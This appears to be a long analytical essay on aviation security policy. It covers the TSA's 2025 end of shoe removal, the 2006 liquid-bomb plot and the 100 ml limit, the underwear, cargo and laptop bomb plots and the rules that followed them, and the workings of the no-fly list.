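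On April 3 Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that the TSA bring back shoe removal immediately. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* described this as the first direct call from a lawmaker to reverse the change. Duckworth called Noem's decision reckless and said Noem had probably made it without properly consulting the TSA. She wanted the TSA to search shoes until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix.

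The TSA did not bring the rule back. At the House Homeland Security Committee's yearly hearing on national security threats, on November 18, 2026, Mullin defended letting passengers keep their shoes on (Associated Press, *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight*, 2026). Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said a classified briefing on the policy had been "very concerning". Mullin replied that the change had never put anyone at risk (Stepheny Price, Fox News, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*, 2026).

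The next day *Newsweek* quoted Schneier making almost the opposite case for the same policy. He told Rahmanan that taking off shoes was one of several checkpoint practices that do not make "us any safer". In the same article Jeffrey Price, the aviation professor who defends screening, warned against judging today's checkpoints by old government audits and asked for more recent tests. There was a more recent test, but its results were classified.

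### A gap in detection is not a measure of risk

If some scanners cannot examine shoes, the shoe-removal rule closed a real gap in screening. But if hardly anyone would have used that gap, the rule could still have been largely theater, and ending it should have reduced security only slightly.

The reported finding is evidence against the simplest version of the security theater charge, that taking off shoes achieved nothing. When passengers put their shoes through an X-ray machine, an officer had a chance to spot a bomb. If they now walk through a scanner that cannot examine shoes, that chance is gone unless a dog, a swab for traces of explosives or an alert officer makes up for it. The finding also weakens Noem's main argument, at least at checkpoints with such scanners, because the equipment there had not replaced the search.

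How much danger this added depends on how many people would try a shoe bomb without the rule, how many more of them the checkpoint catches when shoes come off, how often a bomb that gets aboard destroys the plane, and what attackers do instead of using a shoe bomb. A covert test can help estimate how many more attackers the checkpoint catches, but it provides almost no information about the other factors.

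An invented example shows how much the rule's benefit depends on factors other than detection. Suppose that officers find 70 of every 100 shoe bombs when passengers take off their shoes and none when they keep them on, and that half of the bombs that get aboard destroy the plane. Without the rule, 50 attempts in 100 succeed. With it, 15 do. If terrorists would try this once every 20 years, the rule saves one plane about every 57 years. If they would try once every 200 years, it saves one about every 570 years. The benefit differs tenfold between the two cases, although the gap in detection is the same and looks alarming in both.

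Now suppose the attackers know about the rule and have another plan that works 40 times in 100. They will switch to it, since a shoe bomb would now succeed only 15 times in 100. The rule then prevents 10 disasters per 100 attempts instead of 35. At one attempt every 20 years, it saves one plane every 200 years. Testing the shoe scanners could not show how much the switch had reduced the rule's value.

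No attempted shoe bombing of a US flight has become public in the 17 months since the rule ended in July 2025, but this is also weak evidence for Mullin's view. If terrorists made such attempts at random, once every five years on average, there would still be about a 75 percent chance of seeing none in 17 months. The years before 2025, when no one tried Reid's method at an American checkpoint, are no better as evidence for the old rule.

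Comparisons with other passengers are a little more informative. PreCheck members kept their shoes on for years without a known shoe bombing, but the TSA had vetted them. Millions of people flew from European airports with their shoes on, but European screeners could still single out passengers for a closer search. These cases make it unlikely that many people were waiting for a chance to bring a shoe bomb aboard, but they do not rule out one determined attacker like Reid.

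Investigators could get better evidence by carrying the same mock bombs through the same checkpoints with their shoes on and with their shoes off, often enough to compare the results. They would have to test the whole checkpoint, not just the scanner, because dogs, swabs and officers may catch what a machine misses. Roth made the same point in 2015 when he said the checkpoint "must be considered as a single system". Testing the old procedure would be just as important, because earlier covert tests found that officers at the X-ray machine also miss things. If they missed most mock shoe bombs, bringing back the rule would add little.

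The department's 1,000 covert tests might contain some of this evidence, but the total means little unless we know how many tests involved shoes and how many of those tests officers passed. If all 1,000 had used a mock bomb hidden in a shoe and officers had caught every one, the true miss rate would very probably be below 0.3 percent. If only 20 had done so, the miss rate could be more than 10 percent even if officers had caught all 20. The department could release these numbers without saying which scanners had failed or where.

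The rest of the evidence has to come from intelligence and the plots themselves. An intercepted discussion in which plotters abandoned a shoe-bomb plan because of the checkpoint would be good evidence of deterrence. If they then chose something easier to get aboard, their choice would also show the rule's limits. Such evidence needs careful reading, because Badat gave up his plan before the TSA had a general shoe rule, yet anyone who knew only that the second bombing never happened might have credited the checkpoint.

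On the public evidence, Mullin's claim that the change never put anyone at risk is too strong, because a scanner that cannot examine shoes leaves some risk that the old search reduced. Duckworth's phrase "potentially catastrophic" describes how bad a successful attack would be, not how likely one is. Her proposed remedy is easier to defend. Reports that some scanners miss shoes have been public since February 2026, so the department can no longer count on attackers not knowing. Searching shoes at the affected checkpoints until inspectors confirmed a fix would be much less burdensome than returning to the nationwide rule, and it would be easy to end.

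## The 2006 liquid-bomb plot and the 100 ml limit

In August 2006, British police arrested a group who planned to blow up airliners flying from London to North America, using liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. The TSA responded a few days later by making shoe removal compulsory, although the plot did not involve shoes. The arrests also led to a ban on nearly all liquids in the cabin and then to the 100 ml limit, which many airports have begun to drop only in the last year.

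### How the police found the plot

British investigators were already watching Abdulla Ahmed Ali, a Londoner, when he flew home from Pakistan in June 2006. They secretly opened his luggage, and the contents worried them enough to mount the country's largest surveillance operation up to then, with about 220 extra officers from other forces. Officers followed his associate Assad Sarwar and saw him buying things he had no everyday use for. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, hid a camera and a microphone in a flat that Ali was using. On August 3 the camera filmed Ali and a third man, Tanvir Hussain, building devices. Officers later watched Ali spend two hours in an internet café looking up flight times.

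Police arrested 24 people on the night of August 9. Ali had a memory stick with a list of flights, and prosecutors later named seven, all due to leave Heathrow within about two and a half hours of one another. Lord Justice Thomas (2011), in *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v*, credited British police with discovering the plot, with help from intelligence services and police forces abroad.

None of the plotters had reached a checkpoint, and a search there would probably not have stopped them. Schneier and Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, agreed on this, though they disagreed about most things. Schneier wrote that none of the airplane security measures introduced since September 11 would have prevented the attack. Hawley said the plotters had designed their explosive to get past the equipment and procedures of the time.

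For months, the authorities knew of a plot against airliners and still let passengers carry unlimited liquids. There was reason to wait, since a sudden ban would have warned the plotters and the police were close enough to step in. The British and American governments reportedly disagreed about when the police should act. A senior British official told NBC News that the suspects had not bought tickets, that some had no passports, and that he had wanted more time to gather evidence. The White House denied any dispute.

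### Three trials

The early arrests made the case harder to prove. At the first trial, in 2008, the defendants said they had meant only to stage a political stunt, and Ali said he had planned to let off a small device at Heathrow to frighten people. The jury convicted Ali, Sarwar and Hussain of conspiracy to murder but could not agree whether they had meant to attack aircraft. In September 2009, a second jury found that the three men had meant to attack aircraft. The judge gave them life sentences, with minimum terms of 40 years for Ali, 36 for Sarwar and 32 for Hussain.

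Four other men received life sentences for conspiracy to murder, one in 2009 and three after a third trial in 2010. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in May 2011. It held that jurors in the later trials could judge the evidence fairly despite worldwide publicity about the first verdicts, according to *Practice and Procedure* (2011), a case summary from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Ali then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the publicity had made his trial unfair, but he lost, according to HuffPost UK's *Would-Be Plane Bomber Loses Case*.

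The verdicts matter to the argument about liquids because many people had doubted that the bombs could work. A former British Army intelligence officer called the plot "fiction". In August 2006, Schneier thought that much of the official story about explosive liquids did not make sense. A year later he was still skeptical and wrote that most chemists who had commented thought the plan unrealistic. The Register, a technology news site, had also given the plot very little chance of success, but changed its mind after hearing the evidence at trial. The conspiracy convictions prove what the men intended. They do not prove that the bombs would have destroyed seven airliners, but after 2009 it is hard to believe that officials invented the danger.

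### Liquid bombs before 2006

Terrorists had already used a liquid explosive on an airliner. In December 1994 Ramzi Yousef, who had organized the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, left a small bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight and got off at a stopover. It exploded on the next leg, to Tokyo, and killed a passenger, but the crew landed the plane. Yousef was rehearsing for the Bojinka plot, a plan to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific. Police in Manila uncovered the plot in January 1995 after a fire in the plotters' apartment. Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, had helped plan it and later proposed the September 11 attacks to Osama bin Laden.

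The first general restriction on liquids came nearly 12 years after that bombing, when a second group took up the idea. The 100 ml limit is therefore an odd example of a rule aimed at the last attack, since the last successful attack with a liquid bomb had led to no such rule. The case also counts against the assumption that terrorists never return to an old method, though one repeat does not show how often they do.

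Hawley replied that the TSA had not forgotten Bojinka. He said its officers already trained and tested on the explosive from that plot and on other well-understood ones, but the 2006 version was different. If so, the agency had prepared for a particular recipe that the plotters then changed. A volume limit avoids that problem because it applies to any liquid, including one nobody has thought of yet.

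### The emergency ban

On August 10, 2006, passengers at British airports could take almost nothing into the cabin except travel documents and a wallet. Travelers in the United States could keep their hand luggage but could not carry liquids or gels, except baby formula and prescription medicine in the ticket holder's name. Some American airports searched passengers again at the gate because drinks were still on sale past the checkpoint.

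For *Airport security is poised to finally move on from post-9/11 era*, Santana and Grantham-Philips (2025) talked to Keith Jeffries, who was working for the TSA in Albuquerque when the order came overnight. Staff there had to empty barrels of toothpaste and shampoo every half hour. One barrel held a pair of shoes whose owner had gone on to the gate in socks. A colleague explained to Jeffries that the soles contained gel.

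The disruption was worse in Britain. British Airways canceled 1,280 flights, at an estimated cost of £40 million, and up to 20,000 bags went missing at Heathrow. The head of flight safety at the British pilots' union warned that the industry could not keep this up for long.

Even Schneier thought the emergency measures prudent, "but only temporarily". He reasoned that the police might not have caught everyone, and that a few plotters who feared arrest might try to carry out the attack on their own. That is a good argument for a ban lasting days or weeks. At first, officials knew the method but not who was still free, and they had no quick way to tell a dangerous bottle from a harmless one. As the investigation went on, the chance that an accomplice was still free fell, while the ban burdened travelers and airlines as much as before. When a reader accused Schneier of inconsistency, he replied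 that the measures were "a waste" as permanent changes.

The United States lifted the total ban after about six weeks, in late September, and British airports began to allow small amounts of liquid on November 6. But neither government went back to the old rules. The limit that replaced the ban had no end date, and by then the fear of accomplices was no longer much of a reason for it. The new justification was that anyone might copy the plot and that checkpoints still could not recognize the explosive.

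### Why 100 ml and one bag

The American version, known as 3-1-1, allowed each passenger to carry containers of about three ounces in one clear one-quart bag. The TSA later set the container limit at 3.4 ounces (100 ml), the figure most other countries had adopted.

Hawley gave the fullest public explanation of the limit in *Interview with Kip Hawley* (Schneier, 2007), an email exchange published on Schneier's website. After the arrests, the TSA and national laboratories tested variants of the explosive to find out what it would take to bring down a plane. They concluded that nothing in a small enough container was a serious threat. Hawley said the agency wanted to prohibit only what security required, so it could no longer justify taking away lip gloss and nasal spray.

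The container limit was meant to rule out a bomb that a passenger had already assembled, without requiring officers to know what was in each bottle. The bag limited the total amount each person could bring, so officers did not have to count bottles. Hawley added that the scheme allowed for further measures against several people mixing a bomb after the checkpoint, but he did not specify them.

The limit is better designed than its reputation suggests. Officers can enforce it by sight, with no new machines and little training, and the TSA could introduce it everywhere at once. Its weakness is that the public has to trust the finding it rests on. The agency could not publish how much explosive would destroy an airliner, so outsiders could not check whether three ounces was the right limit or whether five would have been just as safe.

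### Pooling, bins and second attempts

The obvious objection is that several travelers could each bring a bag of small bottles and combine the contents after screening. One traveler could do some of this alone, since a quart bag holds nearly a liter. Hawley replied that TSA research had shown combining small bottles was "not a viable option", but he could not go into specifics. He may well have been right, and there is also a partial answer that does not depend on secret research. A plan that needs more people is easier for the police to discover, and the 2006 group was caught by the kind of surveillance that relies on meetings and phone calls. This makes pooling liquids less attractive, though not impossible.

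Schneier also noted that officers threw confiscated bottles into a pile beside the checkpoint, which he said they would never do if anyone thought the contents were dangerous. Readers of the TSA's blog were still making the same complaint in August 2010, in comments preserved with TSA (2010). They also asked who screened the drinks sold past the checkpoint and why the limit did not apply to aircrew.

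Hawley said that if an officer threw away someone's liquids, the officer did not consider that person a threat. This is a reasonable explanation for the bins, since almost every bottle at a checkpoint is harmless and calling a bomb squad for each would close the airport. But it means that officers decided whether to look further based on their impression of the passenger, not the bottle. Taking water from a traveler the officer had already judged harmless added very little security.

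A more serious problem is that an attacker risks so little by trying. Someone caught with a gun faces the police, but someone caught with a large bottle usually just loses it and walks on. Schneier argued that a terrorist could therefore keep trying until an officer missed the bottle. If officers catch nine large bottles in ten, an attacker who faces no penalty has a 65 percent chance of getting one through in ten tries and about a 90 percent chance in 22. Hawley disputed that attackers face no penalty, because officers could question a suspicious passenger or search his bags more closely. If even one in five catches leads to an arrest, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 36 percent, however many times he is willing to try. The limit therefore protects planes much better when officers respond to some oversized bottles by checking the passengers carrying them, though the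 piles of discarded shampoo suggest that they seldom did.

Medical liquids were exempt from the limit. In an August 2007 blog post archived in *Entries Tagged "TSA"*, Schneier described carrying an opaque 12-ounce bottle labeled "saline" but filled with another liquid onto a plane, after showing it to the officer. The post also quotes Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official working as a consultant for ABC, who had watched film of a test explosion and thought it would persuade travelers that the limits were worth the trouble. The film was relevant to whether liquid bombs were dangerous, but it didn't address the question Schneier's bottle raised about whether the rule kept them off planes.

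The TSA addressed the exemption by testing the liquid itself. In 2007 Hawley said that officers had begun to use handheld devices that could recognize dangerous liquids through a sealed container, along with test strips for open bottles. For patients with large bottles of medicine, detection had thus begun to replace the size limit almost from the start. The agency still tests these liquids. TSA (2025) lists laser scanners for medically necessary liquids of more than 3.4 ounces among the equipment at a new checkpoint in Denver.

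### Scanners replace the limit

Hawley expected an automated system to deal with everyone else's liquids "in the near future", but it took most of two decades. Jeffrey Price, the aviation professor, says ordinary X-ray machines have trouble telling one liquid from another. A CT scanner X-rays the bag from many angles, which lets its software estimate the density of each object and flag any that resemble explosives. An officer can then look closely at only the flagged bottles.

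Heathrow finished fitting CT scanners in all four terminals in January 2026 and dropped the 100 ml limit. The IET, a British engineering institution, put the cost of the upgrade at £1 billion. The airport had been testing the machines since 2019. British airports were supposed to have them by June 2024, but the government gave them another year because of the cost, the complexity of the work and equipment shortages. Heathrow handles about 84 million passengers a year, so if the machines last ten years, the upgrade will cost a little over £1 per passenger, excluding running costs.

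The old rule also took up a good deal of staff time. At least 60 percent of the bags that Heathrow's checkpoints rejected needed a hand search because passengers had forgotten to take out liquids such as toothpaste. These searches also lengthened the lines, and attackers can target a crowd waiting outside a checkpoint.

The change has been less smooth in the European Union. Some airports there had relaxed the limit after installing CT scanners, but in the summer of 2024 the European Commission told them to restore it from September 1 because of a technical problem with the machines. Schiphol, Rotterdam and Eindhoven were among those affected. Adams (2024) reports in *Schiphol, Rotterdam The Hague, and Eindhoven Airports Reinstate 100ml Liquid Limit* that the change at these Dutch airports was unrelated to any new threat. The Commission has since approved some machines for larger containers,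 and airports are again lifting the limit, one at a time.

Zurich raised its limit to two liters on June 26, 2026, after fitting CT scanners in all 26 of its lanes (Adams, 2026, *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*). Shannon, in Ireland, moved to two liters on September 7. It had installed its scanners in 2021 and already let passengers leave liquids in their bags, but it had to upgrade parts of the machines before it could allow larger bottles (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*). In Germany, ntv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026) reported in September that Munich's airport would soon drop the 100 ml limit at every checkpoint.

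Many other European airports still enforce the 100 ml limit, as Su (2026) told Turkish travelers in August in *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*. A passenger can therefore leave Shannon with a full-size bottle of shampoo and lose it at security on the way home. The limits differ because the airports have different screening machines, though the bottle poses the same risk at both.

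### Water for PreCheck members

The United States is further behind. A week after ending the shoe rule in July 2025, Kristi Noem told a conference that she was "questioning" the limit on liquids and that its size might be her next big announcement. She left office without announcing a change. Price thought that even changing the size of the limit deserved much more study than the decision on shoes, and he estimated that CT scanners might take another decade or more to reach every American airport.

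The TSA's September 2026 proposal would let PreCheck members bring water bottles through security but keep the 3.4-ounce limit for other liquids, which makes it much narrower than what Heathrow allows. It depends on machines that can recognize water, and Fox 29 reported that the agency lacked the money to install them nationwide, even if only in PreCheck lanes. According to ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026), the idea is part of a plan for new PreCheck lanes with three-dimensional bag scanners and facial comparison, which the agency expects to take about a year to introduce.

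Allowing only water makes screening easier because the scanner has to recognize just one familiar substance and can treat everything else as suspect. A scanner that clears two liters of any liquid must pick out the dangerous ones among thousands of drinks, lotions and medicines. Restricting the change to PreCheck members adds a background check in case the scanner is wrong. Both restrictions are cautious, though the shortage of money would have forced the TSA to start small anyway.

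### Size or substance

A size limit and a scanner fail in different ways. The limit applies whatever a liquid contains, so a chemist cannot defeat it with a new mixture, but it stops millions of harmless bottles and does not check what is inside the small ones. A scanner can let the harmless bottles through and look for explosives in the rest of the bag, including solids. One of Schneier's objections in 2006 was that money spent on machines for analyzing liquids would be wasted if terrorists switched to solid explosives, but that applies only to machines that cannot examine solids.

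A scanner can detect only what its designers programmed it to recognize, and a mistake in its software may go unnoticed at every airport that uses the same model. When the European Commission lost confidence in some machines in 2024, airports could go back to the 100 ml limit within weeks because it required no equipment. This is a good reason to keep the limit in reserve, but not to enforce it at checkpoints where the scanners work.

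Neither of them covers what passengers wear under their clothes. Schneier told Hawley in 2007 that a metal detector would not find liquid or plastic explosive strapped to someone's body, and asked whether the TSA would wait until somebody tried it.

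## Underwear, printer-cartridge and laptop bombs: a sequence of attacks and rules

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, boarded Northwest Airlines flight 253 in Amsterdam with plastic explosive in his underwear and tried to set it off as the plane neared Detroit. The bomb failed to detonate, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the network's branch in Yemen, had supplied the bomb and would try to bomb aircraft at least twice more in the next three years.

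The rules on shoes and liquids did not cover explosives hidden in underwear. Four days after the attack, Schneier repeated his argument that rules based on the last attack work only if officials guess the next one (*Is aviation security mostly for show?*, 2009).

### Body scanners

The TSA began buying body scanners in 2007, two years before the Detroit attempt. The 9/11 Commission had called for better detection of explosives on passengers in 2004, and Congress made it a priority the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airport Body Scanners*. The TSA first tried machines that blew air over passengers and tested the particles that came loose, but the machines proved unreliable. It then turned to scanners that use radio waves or weak X-rays to show objects under clothing, whether or not they contain metal.

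Before the attempted underwear bombing in December 2009, the TSA planned to install 878 body scanners by 2014 and use them on passengers selected for a second search. Afterward, it raised the number to 1,800 and made the scanner the first check wherever possible.

Each machine cost about $170,000 and needed three staff, and the Congressional Research Service put the full cost at roughly $655,000 a year per scanner. When GAO testified in March 2010, the TSA had not compared costs and benefits for either the old plan or the new one. TSA officials said the scanners had done as well as pat-downs in tests, but GAO still could not tell whether one would have detected Abdulmutallab's bomb. He had also boarded in Amsterdam, and neither scanners nor shoe checks at American checkpoints could screen passengers boarding flights abroad.

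The TSA later scaled back this expansion. In 2012 it cut its target to 1,250 scanners, citing PreCheck and other changes in screening lower-risk passengers, and in 2013 it planned to return to 878, the number it had chosen before the attack. GAO reported in *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) that about 740 scanners were in place by March 2014, and estimated that current and future machines would cost more than $3.5 billion over their lifetimes. GAO also found that about half the airports with scanners had reported no results over two years from drills with mock bombs on those machines. Without those results, the TSA knew little about how well its officers handled the objects that the scanners flagged.

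Scanners cover more than the shoe rule did, since they can reveal many kinds of object anywhere under a passenger's clothes. But passengers could choose a pat-down instead, and an attacker would refuse the scan if the pat-down were gentle. In 2010 the TSA introduced a more thorough pat-down, which caused a public outcry. John Pistole, then the agency's head, defended it by asking what would have happened if Abdulmutallab had been able to skip the scan, expecting only a light search.

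Many checkpoints still had no scanner. In August 2012, the TSA had about 700 machines at more than 180 of the country's roughly 450 commercial airports, and only some passengers at those airports went through them. Scanners also could not detect anything that reached a plane without a passenger carrying it.

### Printer cartridges sent as cargo

AQAP shipped its next bombs in packages instead of sending them with a passenger. On the evening of October 28, 2010, the White House counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, called Pistole about two packages on their way from Yemen to the United States. Saudi Arabia had supplied intelligence that identified the exact packages. Officials found one in the United Arab Emirates and the other in Britain, each with a bomb inside a printer cartridge. At least one bomb had already traveled on a passenger plane.

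Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Pistole whether existing security systems would have found the bombs without the tip. "My professional opinion, no," he replied, according to the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2011).

On November 8, the U.S. government barred toner and ink cartridges of 16 ounces or more from hand luggage and checked bags on domestic passenger flights and those bound for the United States (Bersin and Pistole, 2010). Britain had already banned cartridges over 500 grams from hand luggage, according to The Recycler's *US bans large cartridges from passenger flights* (2010). These limits fitted the plot poorly because the bombers had sent their cartridges as cargo. The American ban also covered some inbound cargo, but an attacker could have shipped a bomb in some other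 object.

Other measures announced that day were less specific to one kind of object. The government stopped all air cargo from Yemen and Somalia, kept high-risk cargo off passenger planes and ordered extra screening for any package it considered high risk. The last two would work only if officials could recognize a risky package in time. But airlines didn't have to send US customs a list of their cargo until four hours before landing, which on a long flight could be well after takeoff. Customs officials acknowledged that they would have flagged the two packages from Yemen as high risk, but only after the packages had reached the United States. Collins compared this with the handling of Abdulmutallab, whom officials had planned to stop after he landed.

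Senator Carl Levin asked why the government could not demand the cargo lists eight or twelve hours ahead. Pistole said that some small carriers lacked the electronic systems to comply, but Levin objected that they would have the same problem at four hours. The agencies said they would work toward getting the information before departure and hoped to start trials by the end of the year. Getting it earlier was a much better response to the plot than a weight limit on cartridges, because it could help officials find a bomb in any kind of package.

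Cargo remained vulnerable for some time. Since August 2010 the TSA had required screening of all cargo on passenger flights leaving American airports, but only about 60 percent of the cargo on passenger flights arriving from abroad was screened. Checks on cargo-only planes were inconsistent.

### The second underwear bomb

For its next known attempt, AQAP returned to the underwear bomb instead of using the gaps in cargo screening. In April 2012 it finished a new device and gave it to a man who had posed as a volunteer for a suicide attack on a US-bound plane. He was an undercover agent recruited by Saudi Arabia, according to the BBC's *Al-Qaeda underwear bomber 'was undercover agent'*, and he took the bomb out of Yemen and delivered it to the CIA.

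DW's *Al Qaeda bomb plot thwarted* reported that American officials described the bomb as an upgrade of the one that had failed over Detroit, but otherwise very similar to AQAP's earlier devices. FBI experts began studying whether it could have passed through airport security. The agent had not yet chosen a flight, and the government had no immediate plans to change procedures at American airports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA thwarts al Qaeda bomber* (2012). A new rule would have added little, since the TSA was already installing scanners to find this kind of bomb.

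AQAP went back to this hiding place even though its own 2009 attack had made it famous. One likely reason is that the hiding place had worked. Abdulmutallab got through the checkpoint and onto the plane, but his bomb failed, so AQAP had more reason to improve the bomb than to hide it somewhere else. The cargo plot, by contrast, had failed because somebody informed on it. Scanners were also far from universal, especially abroad. No public evidence shows how the group reasoned. The liquid plotters of 2006 had also gone back to an old method.

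The informant, like the British surveillance of 2006, was a defense that did not depend on the attackers' method. Scanners might also have stopped the attack, but they were never tested against it.

### The laptop on the Daallo flight

Officials tightened screening of electronics before anyone used a laptop to bomb an airliner. In July 2014 the United States announced extra measures for flights from abroad, and security staff at foreign airports began asking some passengers to switch on their phones and other devices before boarding.

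On February 2, 2016, a bomb in a laptop exploded aboard a Daallo Airlines flight from Mogadishu to Djibouti. It tore a hole in the fuselage and killed the bomber, but the pilots turned back and landed safely. The Somali group al-Shabaab was responsible. Stewart and Mueller (2018) report in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* that the bomber cleared the checkpoint before an airport worker gave him the laptop.

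The attack depended on an employee who could carry things past the checkpoint, so making the passenger switch on the laptop there, or examining it there with a better machine, would have made no difference. Closing that route means vetting and searching airport workers, or checking passengers again at the gate.

### The electronics bans of 2017

Thirteen months later, on March 21, 2017, the United States ordered airlines to keep all electronics larger than a smartphone out of the cabin on direct flights from ten airports in Turkey, the Middle East and North Africa. The airlines had 96 hours to comply. Britain announced a similar ban the same day for direct flights from six countries. According to IATA (2017), the airlines' trade association, the British ban covered about 393 flights a week, or 2.7 percent of scheduled international passenger flights to the UK.

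The Department of Homeland Security's *Q&A* (2017) mentioned the Daallo bomb but did not describe the ban as a response to it alone. The Washington Times (2017) reported that officials had learned, through an Israeli hack of an Islamic State bomb-making cell, that the group was trying to build bombs into electronic devices. So the ban was also an attempt to stop an attack that had not yet happened.

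The laptop bans still let passengers carry phones in the cabin and put laptops in the hold. Passengers could also avoid the bans by starting from, or changing planes at, an airport that was not covered. The American and British lists differed. Only the American list included the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Morocco, and only the British list included Lebanon and Tunisia. Neither included Somalia, where the laptop bombing had taken place.

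In the House of Commons, the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne asked, "Why are they safer in the hold?" Chris Grayling, the transport secretary, said he could not discuss the details, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2017). The hold could be safer because checked bags may go through better explosives detectors than hand luggage does, and because a bomb there has to work with nobody present to set it off. But the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 was in an electronic device in the hold, and laptop batteries that catch fire are harder to deal with there than in the cabin. The department also promised more explosives checks on some bags after they had landed in the United States. Those checks could protect a connecting flight, but not the one that had just arrived.

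IATA called the ban ineffective, and security experts pointed out that a bomber could fly through Europe instead, according to DW's *US laptop ban completely lifted* (2017). That objection is fair, but if screening was weak at the ten airports, the detour would have been a real obstacle because it put the bomber through a second, better checkpoint. Neither government published evidence that would show whether it chose those airports because their screening was weak.

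No laptop bombing of a US-bound or UK-bound flight followed the bans. At the end of July 2017, Australian police arrested men who had tried to get a bomb onto a flight from Sydney to Abu Dhabi. The bans did not apply to that route, but the plotters lived in Sydney, so there is little reason to think they chose it because of the bans.

### Why the American ban ended

At first the department would not say when the ban might end. One item in its questions and answers was why the ban would not go on forever, as the liquid limit had. The department replied that it would last "until the threat changes", and in a later answer wrote "indefinitely". The American ban ended after just under four months, although officials still believed that terrorists were working on laptop bombs.

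John Kelly, then secretary of homeland security, had been warning for months that he might extend the ban, possibly to every flight into the United States. Airlines and European governments fought the idea. The ban was tolerable at ten airports but would have been very expensive at 280. According to Fortune (2017), airlines expected a wider ban to lose them some of their best customers, because business travelers use their laptops on board and pay at least twice the average fare.

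On June 28, 2017, Kelly announced a different approach, requiring all airlines flying to the United States to meet higher security standards. The standards covered about 280 airports in 105 countries and 325,000 passengers a day. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2017) outlined measures including closer screening of passengers and their electronics, more dogs and tighter security around parked aircraft, but the details were secret. Airlines at the ten listed airports could have the ban lifted if they met the standards. Any airline that failed to meet them might face a ban on electronics or lose the right to fly to the United States.

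Kelly said, "We cannot play international whack-a-mole with each new threat." His officials told reporters that the department had spent years catching up with one device after another. Schneier had been making a similar argument, but he wanted the money to go into investigations, while Kelly wanted more screening.

American inspectors then visited the ten airports to check that the new measures were in place. Riyadh's was the last airport removed from the ban, on July 19. The next day the department said that all 180 airlines had adopted the standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. ends airline laptop ban* (2017). Britain lifted its ban more slowly, also as airports improved their security. The UK government's *Changes to UK aviation security* (2017) did not list Jeddah, Riyadh and Beirut as clear of the ban until an update in January 2019.

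Unlike the ban, the new standards included dogs and better passenger screening, which can find explosives that are not in a laptop, and applied at the European airports through which a bomber might have traveled to avoid the ban. Kelly also wanted them to expose "insider threats", the weakness the Daallo bomber had used and that a ban on laptops at the checkpoint did not fix. The ban was still useful as a threat, because it gave airlines that wanted laptops back in the cabin a reason to pay for the improvements.

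But the broader approach was not obviously cheaper or easier. Airline groups complained in July that it no longer matched security to risk, and that they could not get enough screening equipment to meet the deadlines. Because the details were secret, outsiders could confirm that laptops were allowed in cabins again, but not that screening had improved enough to justify lifting the ban.

### One enemy or several

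At the 2010 cargo hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman read out a list by James Loy, a former head of the TSA. In the list, terrorists responded to each new measure, from cockpit doors to the limit on liquids, with a new kind of bomb. Lieberman then said he supported all of the measures.

The underwear bomb of 2009 avoided the rules on both shoes and liquids, which fits fairly well with the idea of a single opponent who studies each new rule and finds a way around it. AQAP's change from a passenger to a package ten months later also fits, but the new American scanners probably did not cause it. In February 2010 the TSA had only 40 of the radio-wave machines in place and was just starting to install the X-ray type, and none of them stood between Yemen or Amsterdam and a plane to the United States. The group already had reason to try something else, because its first bomb had failed and its bomber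 was in prison.

The later attacks fit this pattern less well. AQAP returned to underwear bombs when many more scanners were in use, and al-Shabaab attacked a flight out of Mogadishu that the American rules on cartridges and scanners did not affect. Al-Shabaab's plan depended more on an accomplice at the airport than on any TSA rule.

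## No-fly lists: screening people instead of objects

The no-fly list screens passengers by who they are, unlike the rules on knives, shoes, liquids and laptops, which cover what they carry. It is the US government's list of people who may not board any flight to, from, within or over the country. The list applies whatever method of attack a person plans to use, as did the police work that stopped the liquid plot. Its weakness is that somebody has to suspect the attacker before he flies.

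### From nomination to boarding pass

The no-fly list is a small part of the terrorist watchlist, which the FBI's Threat Screening Center maintains. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a listing begins when an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. Nominations for suspected links to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger classified database called TIDE. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. The Threat Screening Center then accepts or rejects the nomination.

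A nomination needs enough identifying detail for a screener to recognize the person, and enough evidence to justify the suspicion. The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance*, a leaked government rulebook, gives each requirement its own chapter. The evidence standard is reasonable suspicion, and no judge approves a listing beforehand. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), the nominating agency must have specific information that, taken as a whole, makes it reasonable to suspect that the person is engaging, has engaged, or intends to engage in terrorism. American police need about the same level of suspicion to stop someone on the street.

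To be put on the no-fly list, a person must also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the United States or a US government facility abroad, or pose a threat of violent terrorism anywhere and be capable of carrying it out. The government can therefore ban people from flying even if they have never shown any interest in airplanes. People on two other subsets of the watchlist, the Selectee and Expanded Selectee lists, get extra searches at the airport and sometimes an air marshal on their flight. Most people on the watchlist are foreigners, and many will never try to board a plane to the United States.

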